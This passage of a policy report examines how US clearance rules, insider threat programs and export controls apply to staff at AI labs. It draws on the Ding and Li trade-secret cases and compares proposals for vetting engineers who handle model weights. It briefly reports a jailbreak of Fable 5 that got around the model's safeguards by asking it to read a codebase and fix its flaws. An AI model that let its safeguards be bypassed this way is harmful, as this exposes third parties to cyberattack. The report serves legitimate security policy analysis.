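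The adjudicative guidelines also apply to "sensitive positions," whose holders could seriously harm national security even without classified access. But the definition covers only jobs within an agency or in support of one, so an engineer who develops a model for the general market would not normally hold such a position. NISPOM also gives the lab no way to request a clearance on the grounds that a job is sensitive.

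The citizenship rule excludes more people. Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance, not permanent residents, however long they have lived in the country. In rare cases, DCSA can give a noncitizen a limited access authorization, but only if the person has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, no suitable citizen is readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves.

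Even then, the authorization never covers Top Secret, intelligence or nuclear weapons information. It covers other information only if the government has approved its release to the person's home country. A British engineer with unique knowledge of a model might get access to a Secret project under these rules but could not work on a copy on a Top Secret network. Since many researchers at US labs were born abroad, a lab may have to staff its classified project with people who know the model less well.

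### Checks that resemble a clearance

A public trust determination covers a job that involves no classified information but in which misconduct could damage government operations or public confidence. Walsh and colleagues explain that the agency decides whether the person is fit for the job. A lab's contractor staff might need this approval to work on an agency's unclassified systems, but it would not give them access to classified information.

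An employer uses background checks to make its own decision about whom to hire or trust. A lab usually hires a private firm to check a candidate's criminal record, past jobs and references, and it can apply the same standards to citizens and foreigners. It cannot search the government's counterterrorism or counterintelligence files.

An export license is permission to share controlled technology with a foreign person. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a lab may need one before it shows such technology to a foreign employee, even in a California office. Officials consider the technology and which country the employee comes from, without the kind of investigation that a clearance requires. The rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a green card holder may be able to work with the technology without a license but still be unable to get a clearance.

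### The engineer who works on the commercial copy

Suppose a research engineer at the lab can read and copy all the weights on the commercial servers but has no part in the classified project. Even if the engineer is a US citizen with a spotless record, the lab cannot request a clearance, because the job requires no access to classified information. DCSA will not investigate the engineer's finances or foreign ties, and continuous vetting will not flag a suspicious payment. The government vets the colleagues who maintain the classified copy, even though a thief could get the same weights from the engineer. Vetting people in the engineer's position would require a new rule.

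If a lab moved an engineer to a classified project but let them keep their access to its commercial servers, DCSA would investigate the engineer and enroll them in continuous vetting. This could help protect both the classified and commercial copies of the model to some extent, because a foreign intelligence service could use a bribe or a threat to get either one. But the engineer would be vetted only because they had joined the classified project.

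The lab also could not make full use of what the process uncovered. If the engineer disclosed on the questionnaire that relatives lived under a hostile government, the security officer who checked the form could not tell the team that controls access to the commercial weights. If DCSA later revoked the clearance, it would notify the lab, and NISPOM would require the lab to cut off the engineer's access to classified information immediately, but not access to the commercial weights.

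## Insider threat programs tested against AI trade secret thefts

A cleared lab must also run an insider threat program, an organized effort to detect staff who may steal, leak or sabotage. This is the NISPOM requirement most relevant to an engineer who copies files from the lab's own servers, because the company itself monitors staff continuously. Several alleged or proven thefts from AI developers have reached American courts, and the court records contain enough dates to examine what such a program would have noticed, and how soon.

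### What a cleared company must do

NISPOM makes one senior official responsible for setting up and running the program. If the facility security officer is a different person, that officer must also be part of the program. The program has to gather, combine and report available information that points to an insider threat. Combining matters because the information is usually spread across departments, and each piece might look harmless on its own. In a lab, human resources would know about a grievance, managers would know about a long trip abroad, and the security team would have the network logs.

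A company must report adverse information about its cleared employees, including those whose clearances are still in process. The Code of Federal Regulations defines adverse information broadly, as anything that reflects badly on an employee's integrity or character, suggests that the employee may be less able to protect classified information, or indicates an insider threat.

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which NISPOM applies to contractors, requires employees themselves to report personal foreign travel, certain continuing relationships with foreigners, and some kinds of worrying behavior by cleared colleagues. Those with Top Secret access must also report direct involvement in a foreign business. Contractors the Pentagon supervises had until August 2022 to start reporting foreign travel to it.

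The insider threat program's staff learn the basics of counterintelligence, how to respond to a suspected insider, and the laws on handling employees' records. Other cleared employees learn how foreign intelligence services recruit insiders and which signs to report. They take this training before they first see classified information and every year afterwards.

The company must also monitor what users do on its classified computer systems, so that it can spot behavior typical of an insider threat.

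### Which duties reach the commercial side

NISPOM's monitoring requirement covers only classified systems. If a lab kept classified and commercial copies of the same model weights, it would have to monitor what engineers do with the classified copy on any classified system it runs, but NISPOM would not require it to monitor the commercial servers.

The reporting duties go further because they apply to a person. If an engineer with a clearance uploaded unclassified commercial training code to a private account, the lab would have to report it because the act reflects badly on the engineer's integrity. The engineer would also have to report foreign travel, even a vacation unrelated to the classified project.

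NISPOM defines an insider as a cleared person with authorized access to government or company resources, so the program does not cover staff without clearances. Harm to a company's own information counts as an insider threat only to the extent that it affects the company's duty to protect classified information. Even a cleared engineer's theft of a training method might not qualify.

A lab could satisfy NISPOM with an insider threat program that covered thirty people on a government project and left out the several hundred who build its models. It can choose to cover everyone, and would need to if it aimed for SL3.

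### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers and was allowed to read confidential documents about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he took more than two thousand pages between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was not charged with stealing any model's weights.

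The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecutors' chronology. Ding made his first upload to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022. About three weeks later, he began receiving emails from the head of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, indicating that he had been offered the job of chief technology officer. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it," referring to Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

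Google already had much of what an insider threat program needs. It restricted the documents to employses whose work required them and logged file transfers to cloud storage. It ran data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving a network, and limited network access for employees traveling in China. It also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Ding changed the form of the documents before uploading them, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

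On December 2, 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected the upload, and an investigator questioned him on December 8. He said he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the thousand or more files he had uploaded earlier. According to trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to a personal computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26.

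Google found the earlier uploads only on or about December 29, after it learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It suspended his access and searched his past network activity. It also reviewed camera footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, more than 19 months after the first upload and the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

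Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed just over 500 stolen files, half the number in the later version, so even the investigators' count rose after the arrest. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

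Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on August 20 but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria found that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government." The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone. His lawyers described the documents as personal notes to help him remember his work.

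On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

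### xAI and its former engineers

No trial has tested xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li, who joined the company in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked across all its technology. xAI sued him on August 28, 2025. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, the complaint alleges that Li uploaded confidential files to a personal storage system on July 25 and tried to conceal it. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on August 1 he signed a certificate that he had kept nothing.

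xAI says it discovered the upload on August 11, in a routine security review after Li had left. That was 17 days after the alleged theft. Li then admitted the theft in a handwritten document, according to the complaint, at a meeting that his criminal defense lawyer attended. Courthouse News reports that the files allegedly included xAI's entire source code base and that OpenAI later withdrew its job offer.

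Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on September 2. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a verdict. Li's lawyer worried that complying could incriminate him in a possible criminal case, and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his electronics had been seized.

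xAI accused a second engineer of copying files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting at which Elon Musk spoke. It also sued OpenAI, claiming that its rival had encouraged employees to steal. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. She reasoned that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal. The ruling leaves labs with little legal protection against the loss of algorithmic secrets through ordinary hiring. A court can order someone to delete files, but it can't make an engineer forget a training method.

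### Which controls would have caught them

The citizenship rule would normally have kept both men out of a cleared job, since PPC Land describes Li as a Chinese national too. If the law had required a clearance for their work, it would have prevented both the proven theft and the alleged one, but only by excluding every noncitizen, including the many who steal nothing. It would not have stopped a citizen from committing the same theft.

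The table therefore assumes that each man was hired anyway and that his employer then applied each control to its commercial work. The entries are judgments based on the published dates, and those for Li assume xAI's account is true.

| Control | Ding at Google | Li at xAI, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before hiring | Almost certainly not. The first known upload came three years after he joined. | Probably not. The upload came 17 months after he joined. |
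| Continuous vetting | Possibly, from October 2022, through his five-month stay in China. By then he had been uploading files for five months. | No. He resigned three days after the upload. |
| Reporting of foreign contacts, travel and business | By October 2022 if he had reported honestly, which is doubtful. | No. His new employer was American. |
| Monitoring of data movement | Yes, in principle on May 21, 2022. Google found the main theft in December 2023. | Yes, in principle on July 25, 2025. xAI found the upload 17 days later. |

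Vetting before hiring does badly against these thefts because the motives seem to have appeared later. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that prosecutors argued Ding copied more documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. A background investigation in 2019, when Google hired him, could not have found his startup because it did not exist yet. xAI already ran background checks, and if its account is correct, Li passed them.

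Continuous vetting might have flagged Ding's long stay in China. But it is ordinary for a Chinese national to visit China, and a reviewer who didn't know about the uploads would have had little reason to investigate. Li's finances might also have produced an alert, since he received about $7 million from selling xAI shares in the days before the alleged theft, but the sales had an innocent explanation because xAI had arranged them itself. Even a suspicious reviewer would probably have been too late, because Li was gone in three days and the Department of Homeland Security takes far longer than that, on average, to review an alert.

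A duty to report foreign ties depends on the honesty of the person who has them. Google's employment agreement already prohibited outside work that conflicted with its business, and Ding ignored it. The duty might still have helped, because if Google had found an unreported trip or directorship, it could have suspended his access without first proving a theft. The colleague who scanned his badge would also have faced a clear rule against helping him, although someone willing to fake a badge record might have ignored that rule too.

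Monitoring data movement is the only control in the table that could have caught both men on the first day, but it works only if someone acts on the data in time. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody appears to have connected them until Google had another reason to search. If the investigator who questioned him on December 8 had first checked his full transfer history, Google could have found the larger theft three weeks earlier and kept him from downloading the files to his own computer. That check would have taken little effort, and it is the kind of work NISPOM means by gathering and combining information.

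A review after an employee leaves can identify a thief, but by then the files may be anywhere. A system that blocked large uploads to personal accounts, or held them until a second person approved, could have stopped Li's alleged theft. It would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because engineers move large files all day. A lab could limit these interruptions by applying the strictest rules to its weights and core training code, and to anyone who is about to leave.

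NISPOM requires monitoring of user activity, the most effective control in these cases, but only on classified systems. Ding and Li both worked on commercial systems. Even if either company had held a facility clearance and followed all the accompanying rules, the manual would not have required it to do more to detect these uploads. xAI had gone further than the law required of most companies. It told the court that it had adopted a federal standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information, along with security training and device encryption.

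### Cleared people who leaked anyway

Vetting and monitoring have also failed together on the government's own networks. Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance and shared classified documents with friends on the chat service Discord in 2022 and early 2023. His supervisors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him the next month to stop exploring material he did not need. A colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job again early in 2023. The FBI arrested him that April, after the documents had spread across the internet, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

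The Air Force Inspector General's review, released in December 2023, put the primary blame on Teixeira's own choices but also blamed members of his unit who knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. Some deliberately left details out of their reports because they feared that security officials would overreact. The review also found weak supervision, especially on night shifts, when Teixeira worked largely unobserved. It concluded that full reporting would probably have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The unit had training and reporting rules similar to those NISPOM imposes on companies, but the people responsible for following them failed to do so.

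Joshua Schulte's case is closer to a frontier lab's situation. Schulte was a cleared software developer in a CIA unit that built hacking tools, and in April 2016 he stole a large archive of them. The CIA learned of the theft in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. In October 2017, a CIA task force reported that the unit had prioritized building tools over securing them. Staff shared administrator passwords, the network had no effective controls on removable storage, and nobody monitored user activity. The task force warned that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had received the tools and had not published them. In 2024, a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

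These two cases are evidence against relying on clearances alone. The CIA took 11 months to discover Schulte's theft, and did so only because someone published the files. Google, which had no clearance process for Ding's job, took 19 months to find his first uploads, but its logs let it reconstruct what he took. Vetting may still help. Millions of Americans hold clearances and very few become known leakers, although nobody knows how many more there would be without vetting.

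### The thefts that never reach court

The AI cases consist of one conviction and two sets of untested allegations. They are enough to show that a particular control failed or could have worked in a particular place, but not to estimate how often insiders steal from labs or what share of thefts a program based on NISPOM would prevent.

The missing cases could bias the picture in both directions. When a control stops an upload or deters an attempt, there is usually nothing to prosecute, so lawsuits overrepresent failures. Undetected thefts are also missing, and they are probably the more skillful ones. Ding promoted his company to investors at a conference, and Li left for a direct competitor, which gave their employers reasons to look. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

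Companies also decide which thefts become public. A lab may prefer to fire someone quietly, and it has no general duty to disclose a theft, although a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would impose a reporting duty on AI contractors. Court papers may also make Google's and xAI's controls look stronger than they were in practice. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so prosecutors and plaintiffs have a reason to describe a company's security generously.

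None of these cases involves the proven theft of a frontier model's weights, or an insider whom an intelligence service recruited and trained. Such an insider could stay in the job for years, copy only what the work plausibly required, and pass on the most valuable methods in conversation. Data monitoring would miss the conversations, and the lab might never have a reason to search the logs.

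## Proposals to vet lab staff who handle sensitive models

The clearance rules do not cover an engineer who works only on a lab's commercial models. Linwei Ding at Google and Xuechen Li at xAI both held such jobs. Several proposals since 2025 would extend vetting to these employees, but they differ over who should do the vetting and how much an employee's nationality should count. In June 2026 the government imposed a cruder rule that cut off one company's foreign employees without vetting anyone.

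### The export-control order of June 2026

The order drew on the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades, according to the July 2026 Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

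On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting two of its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company now needed a license to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. DW, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the order could also have stopped Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models.

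The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The Independent's *‘Dangerous’ AI ban could leave US defenses exposed, experts warn* (2026) reports that warnings from Amazon researchers led to the order. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said that the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Both sides described a worry about what users might do with the model, which shutting out Anthropic's foreign engineers did little to address.

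Nearly a week later, many of the company's workers still did not know why the government had acted, NDTV reported. On June 26 the administration approved the release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model to a small group of trusted partners, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and customers began to regain access the next day.

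The decision to lift the controls applied only to those two models, so the government could send another lab a similar letter. Just Security, drawing on The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, says that officials had already floated barring foreign employees at all US labs from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that such a general rule could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them.

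### Vetting inside technology control plans

Companies with export-controlled technology usually manage foreign employees' access through a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security calls for a plan at every frontier lab whose foreign employees might have access to controlled information.

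AI labs should log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. Companies in other industries log who opened which stored file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon might receive such information in its answer.

The lab would vet its employees in proportion to the damage each could do:

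- Most would need only a check of their citizenship or immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities, would also face a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the lab would judge them by standards adapted from the government's adjudicative guidelines.

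The review of contacts comes from the State Department's arms export rules. Under one provision, an employer deciding whether to give a person controlled arms information can look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs that the person might pass the information on. Nationality alone does not bar access.

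Someone who passes vetting might still need a license. The Commerce Department's rules let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work until it has an answer. The government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals to receive arms information, and a lab can't always predict whether a model's output will fall under the arms rules or the Commerce Department's. Just Security concludes that labs would probably have to exclude Chinese employees from some weapons-related tests, though not from working with the models in general.

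The plan protects less well against theft than against accidental exports. Showing model weights to an American is not an export, so the deemed-export rule gives a lab no reason to vet American engineers. The three grades depend on access, so the lab could apply them to everyone, but the rule would not require it. Even for foreign staff, the rule covers only controlled technology, and the weights of a commercial model may not qualify.

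### A private clearance system

The SL5 draft standard has no such gap for Americans, because Thiergart and colleagues base its personnel rules on the access each job gives. A lab that adopted it would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level one to custody of the weights at level five, and review the assignments every year.

Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86," modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The lab would check the answers against sources a private company can lawfully use. For levels four and five, it would also interview employees and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at level one and every 13 months at level five, far more often than cleared contractor staff update their government questionnaire.

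Under that schedule, Google would have rescreened Ding at least once between his first upload and the FBI's search of his home, although he might have lied on the form.

The obligations also increase with each level. Employees at level three must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level four adds notice of travel, and level five adds restrictions that continue after the employee leaves. Only people at level five may go unescorted into the rooms that house the protected systems, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a level-five custodian, must approve operations on the weights. The lab can suspend a person's access if warning signs appear.

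Thiergart and colleagues say this is the closest private vetting can feasibly come to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5. If the FBI had seen an applicant meet a foreign intelligence officer, the lab could not find out. The draft therefore suggests that labs may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. The two-person rules partly make up for weak vetting, because a bribed engineer would need an accomplice or have to deceive a colleague.

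The standard is voluntary. The draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, which suggests that the labs take the standard seriously, but it says those acknowledged do not necessarily endorse it.

### Screening designed by the government

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes a two-to-three-year national program, led by the White House, to develop the means of reaching SL5. Under the program, the cybersecurity agency CISA would work with DCSA to design screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo wants a process that doesn't slow hiring too much. The essay does not specify what the screening would check, who would carry it out or what would happen to someone who failed. It also leaves open whether the government should require labs to adopt the program's measures, pay them to do so or rely on them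 to volunteer.

Nevo accepts that such screening might need exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission requires companies that run nuclear power plants to investigate anyone who will have unescorted access to the protected parts of a plant, including with an FBI criminal record check. This duty comes with running a plant, whether or not the job involves classified information. A similar law for AI could cover a lab's commercial servers even if the lab had no government contracts.

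The sprint would protect staff as well as vet them. Nevo wants clear procedures for employees to contact government agencies if they receive threats or notice suspicious activity, and says that people who could undermine critical systems on their own may one day need special protection. This would help with coercion, which vetting handles badly because an intelligence service can threaten the relatives of an engineer with a clean record.

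### Government clearances for commercial staff

Arnold's 2025 proposal included staff clearances at labs with the riskiest models. Congress has considered clearances in a different setting, through a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act that calls for an AI security playbook. According to ClearanceJobs, the playbook's subjects include insider threats, the protection of model weights and clearance adjudications. The outlet gives the example of a government program that builds advanced AI in a highly secure environment. Cleared engineers in such a program would work on the government's own models, so the playbook would not by itself bring clearances to a lab's commercial staff.

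To clear those staff, Congress could create a new ground for clearances, such as access to the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

The government could also satisfy the current rules by giving lab employees access to classified information. Nevo recommends faster clearances for key industry staff so that they can receive intelligence about threats to AI systems. Anyone cleared to receive it would also go through an investigation and continuous vetting. But Nevo presents this as a way to share information, and the "key" staff are more likely to be executives and security chiefs than the engineers who handle model weights.

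Clearances would also be hard to introduce in a hurry. LawAI found that existing mechanisms don't support bringing in outside AI experts as quickly as a national security crisis would require. If the government began clearing a lab's staff only after it had proof of spies there, the process would take the usual several months, and probably longer with hundreds of applicants at once.

### Three employees under each proposal

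Suppose a lab employs a product engineer from India, a Chinese citizen who evaluates whether models can help people make weapons, and an American engineer who can move raw weights. The first two are not permanent residents. The table compares how each employee would fare under the proposals. Where a proposal leaves the details open, the entries involve some judgment.

| Approach | Product engineer (Indian) | Weapons evaluator (Chinese) | Weights engineer (American) |
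|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 order, applied to every lab | Loses access to the models | Loses access to the models | Keeps access without vetting |
| Technology control plan | Status and list checks | Review of foreign contacts; probably barred from some weapons tests | Strictest checks, but only if the lab includes Americans |
| SL5 draft standard | Private questionnaire, repeated about every 18 months | Private questionnaire, probably with reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Private questionnaire and interviews, repeated every 13 months; two-person rules |
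| Nevo's sprint | Probably no new checks | Probably screening designed by CISA and DCSA | The same screening; perhaps a clearance for threat briefings |
| Government clearances for sensitive jobs | No clearance needed | Ineligible for an ordinary clearance, so must change jobs | Government investigation and continuous vetting |

The order, the control plan and the clearance rule all put the evaluator's job at risk, and the lab could lose an expert on what its models can do. The SL5 draft would let the evaluator stay, subject to checks that can't draw on government files. Only the June order would much affect the product engineer. It would cut off the engineer, who has no access to the weights, without vetting the American who has the most dangerous access.

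None of these three jobs requires much knowledge of the lab's algorithmic secrets, which RAND describes as spread across code, documents, conversations and memory. Strictly vetting everyone who knows an important method would cover a large part of a lab's research staff, which would make the objections below much stronger.

### Foreign talent

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security cites that figure and newer ones from MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US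 institutions.

These numbers show how much American AI research relies on people from abroad, but they overstate how many a citizenship rule would exclude. Some foreign-born researchers have become US citizens, and a degree from Beijing does not make someone a Chinese national. The figures also cover researchers in general, because the labs do not publish their own. The share of lab staff who could not get a clearance is probably well below 70 percent, though still large enough that moving them all would disrupt any lab.

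Vetting might lead some researchers to leave the country. Just Security notes that China recruits foreign researchers through programs such as Qiming, and that Xi Jinping has set a goal of gaining an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035. Just Security does not estimate how many would leave, and high pay and abundant computing power would keep many in the United States. But a researcher who returned to China would take knowledge of an American lab's methods with them, so vetting could itself cause leaks.

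Supporters of tighter limits can point to Ding, and to Li if xAI's allegations are true. *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton 2026), an October 2026 post on the conservative site HotAir, reported that OpenAI had uncovered a spy at its office. Such cases justify close checks on people with sensitive access, but they are much weaker grounds for barring the Indian product engineer.

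### Employment law and secret findings

A lab that excluded foreigners on its own initiative could break federal law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on national origin, and immigration law bars most employers from favoring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. Both laws have exceptions for certain government requirements, which gives labs a reason to want federal rules. Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. This is fairer, but an employee with parents in Shanghai will still have more contacts to explain than one with parents in Ohio, and might argue in court that the test in effect discriminates by nationality.

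Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act creates another obstacle. The act applies when an employer uses an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorization and let the person request a copy of the report, so a spy could learn what the company had noticed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

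Just Security suggests two remedies. Congress could override the state's procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Or the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep its counterintelligence findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation on access.

The second remedy resembles the clearance system, but agencies have less clear authority to investigate an engineer who needs no classified access and advise a private employer on the result. Under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, agencies may help willing labs vet personnel. But a memorandum can't override state law or give agencies powers that Congress has not granted, so a statute would be a safer basis.

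Such a statute would also have to deal with mistakes. Few labs would ignore a counterintelligence agency's warning, so in practice an employee would lose the job if the agency recommended against them. Just Security's proposal does not include hearings like those for contractors' employees who face losing a clearance, so an engineer whom the government mistook for someone else might never learn why the lab had withdrawn access. Congress could give lab employees a similar hearing and let the judge see evidence that the employee could not.

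## Cybersecurity clauses in ordinary defense contracts

Vetting a lab's commercial staff would need new rules, but the Pentagon already uses its contracts for unclassified work to impose security duties on companies that have no classified access. These duties apply to unclassified computers, where a lab keeps its commercial models. Whether the duties cover the models depends on whose information the computers handle.

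### Protecting information and reporting break-ins

The main clause comes from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the government's purchasing rules. Under *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), or clause 7012, a contractor must provide "adequate security" on any of its own unclassified systems that process, store or transmit covered defense information. Covered defense information is controlled unclassified information (CUI) that the Pentagon supplies for a contract, or that the contractor collects or develops to carry it out. CUI is not secret, but a law or government policy requires agencies to protect it. Engineering drawings of a weapon are a typical example.

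The contractor must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects a covered system or covered information on that system. The contractor must find out which computers, accounts and data the intruder compromised, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. It must also send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's cyber crime center and give investigators further access if they ask.

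If hackers entered the part of a lab's network that holds CUI and moved from there to the servers that hold its commercial weights, the lab would have to report the break-in and check those servers too, though the check would be for stolen government information. If the hackers went straight to the commercial servers and never touched a covered system, the clause would not require a report.

### The 110 requirements and the score

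On most covered systems, "adequate security" means meeting at least Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has published a third revision, but ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation* describes a Pentagon order that holds contractors to the second. That version has 110 requirements in 14 families, according to DoD CIO's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards*. A lab would have to use multifactor authentication, keep audit logs, encrypt CUI and screen people before giving them access to systems that hold it.

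According to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not implemented. Scores can fall as low as −203. The rules give credit for partial implementation only in limited cases, and eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* lists multifactor authentication as one of them.

A company can sometimes pass with gaps if it closes them within 180 days. According to Ancitus, a training site for contractors, the minimum score is 88 and a company may postpone only one-point requirements, with one exception for encryption. A lab that lacked multifactor authentication and four one-point requirements would score 101 but still fail, because multifactor authentication is worth five points.

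The score covers only the systems the company includes in the assessment. A lab could put its Pentagon work on a small separate network and score 110 there, while keeping its models on servers that nobody had assessed.

### Who checks the company

For years, a contractor needed a current score to win work involving CUI, but the Pentagon set no minimum score. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to make companies show that they met the requirements before winning a contract. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes its three levels. The last column shows the status since July 2026, when the Pentagon suspended much of the program.

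| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who assesses under the full program | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, such as nonpublic contract documents | 15 | The company, every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an accredited outside organization, every three years | The company only |
| 3 | CUI that needs more protection | The same 110 plus 24 | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years | Suspended |

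At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

### Where a model may run

If a contractor uses an outside cloud provider to store or process covered information for a contract, clause 7012 requires the provider to meet the equivalent of FedRAMP's Moderate baseline. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the security of cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to do a full review itself. Which of its three baselines applies (Low, Moderate or High) depends on how much harm a breach could do.

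When a contractor runs a cloud service on the Pentagon's behalf, a different clause, 252.239-7010, applies the Pentagon's own cloud security guide. The guide sorts services by impact level:

- Level 2 is for public information and other data that need little protection.
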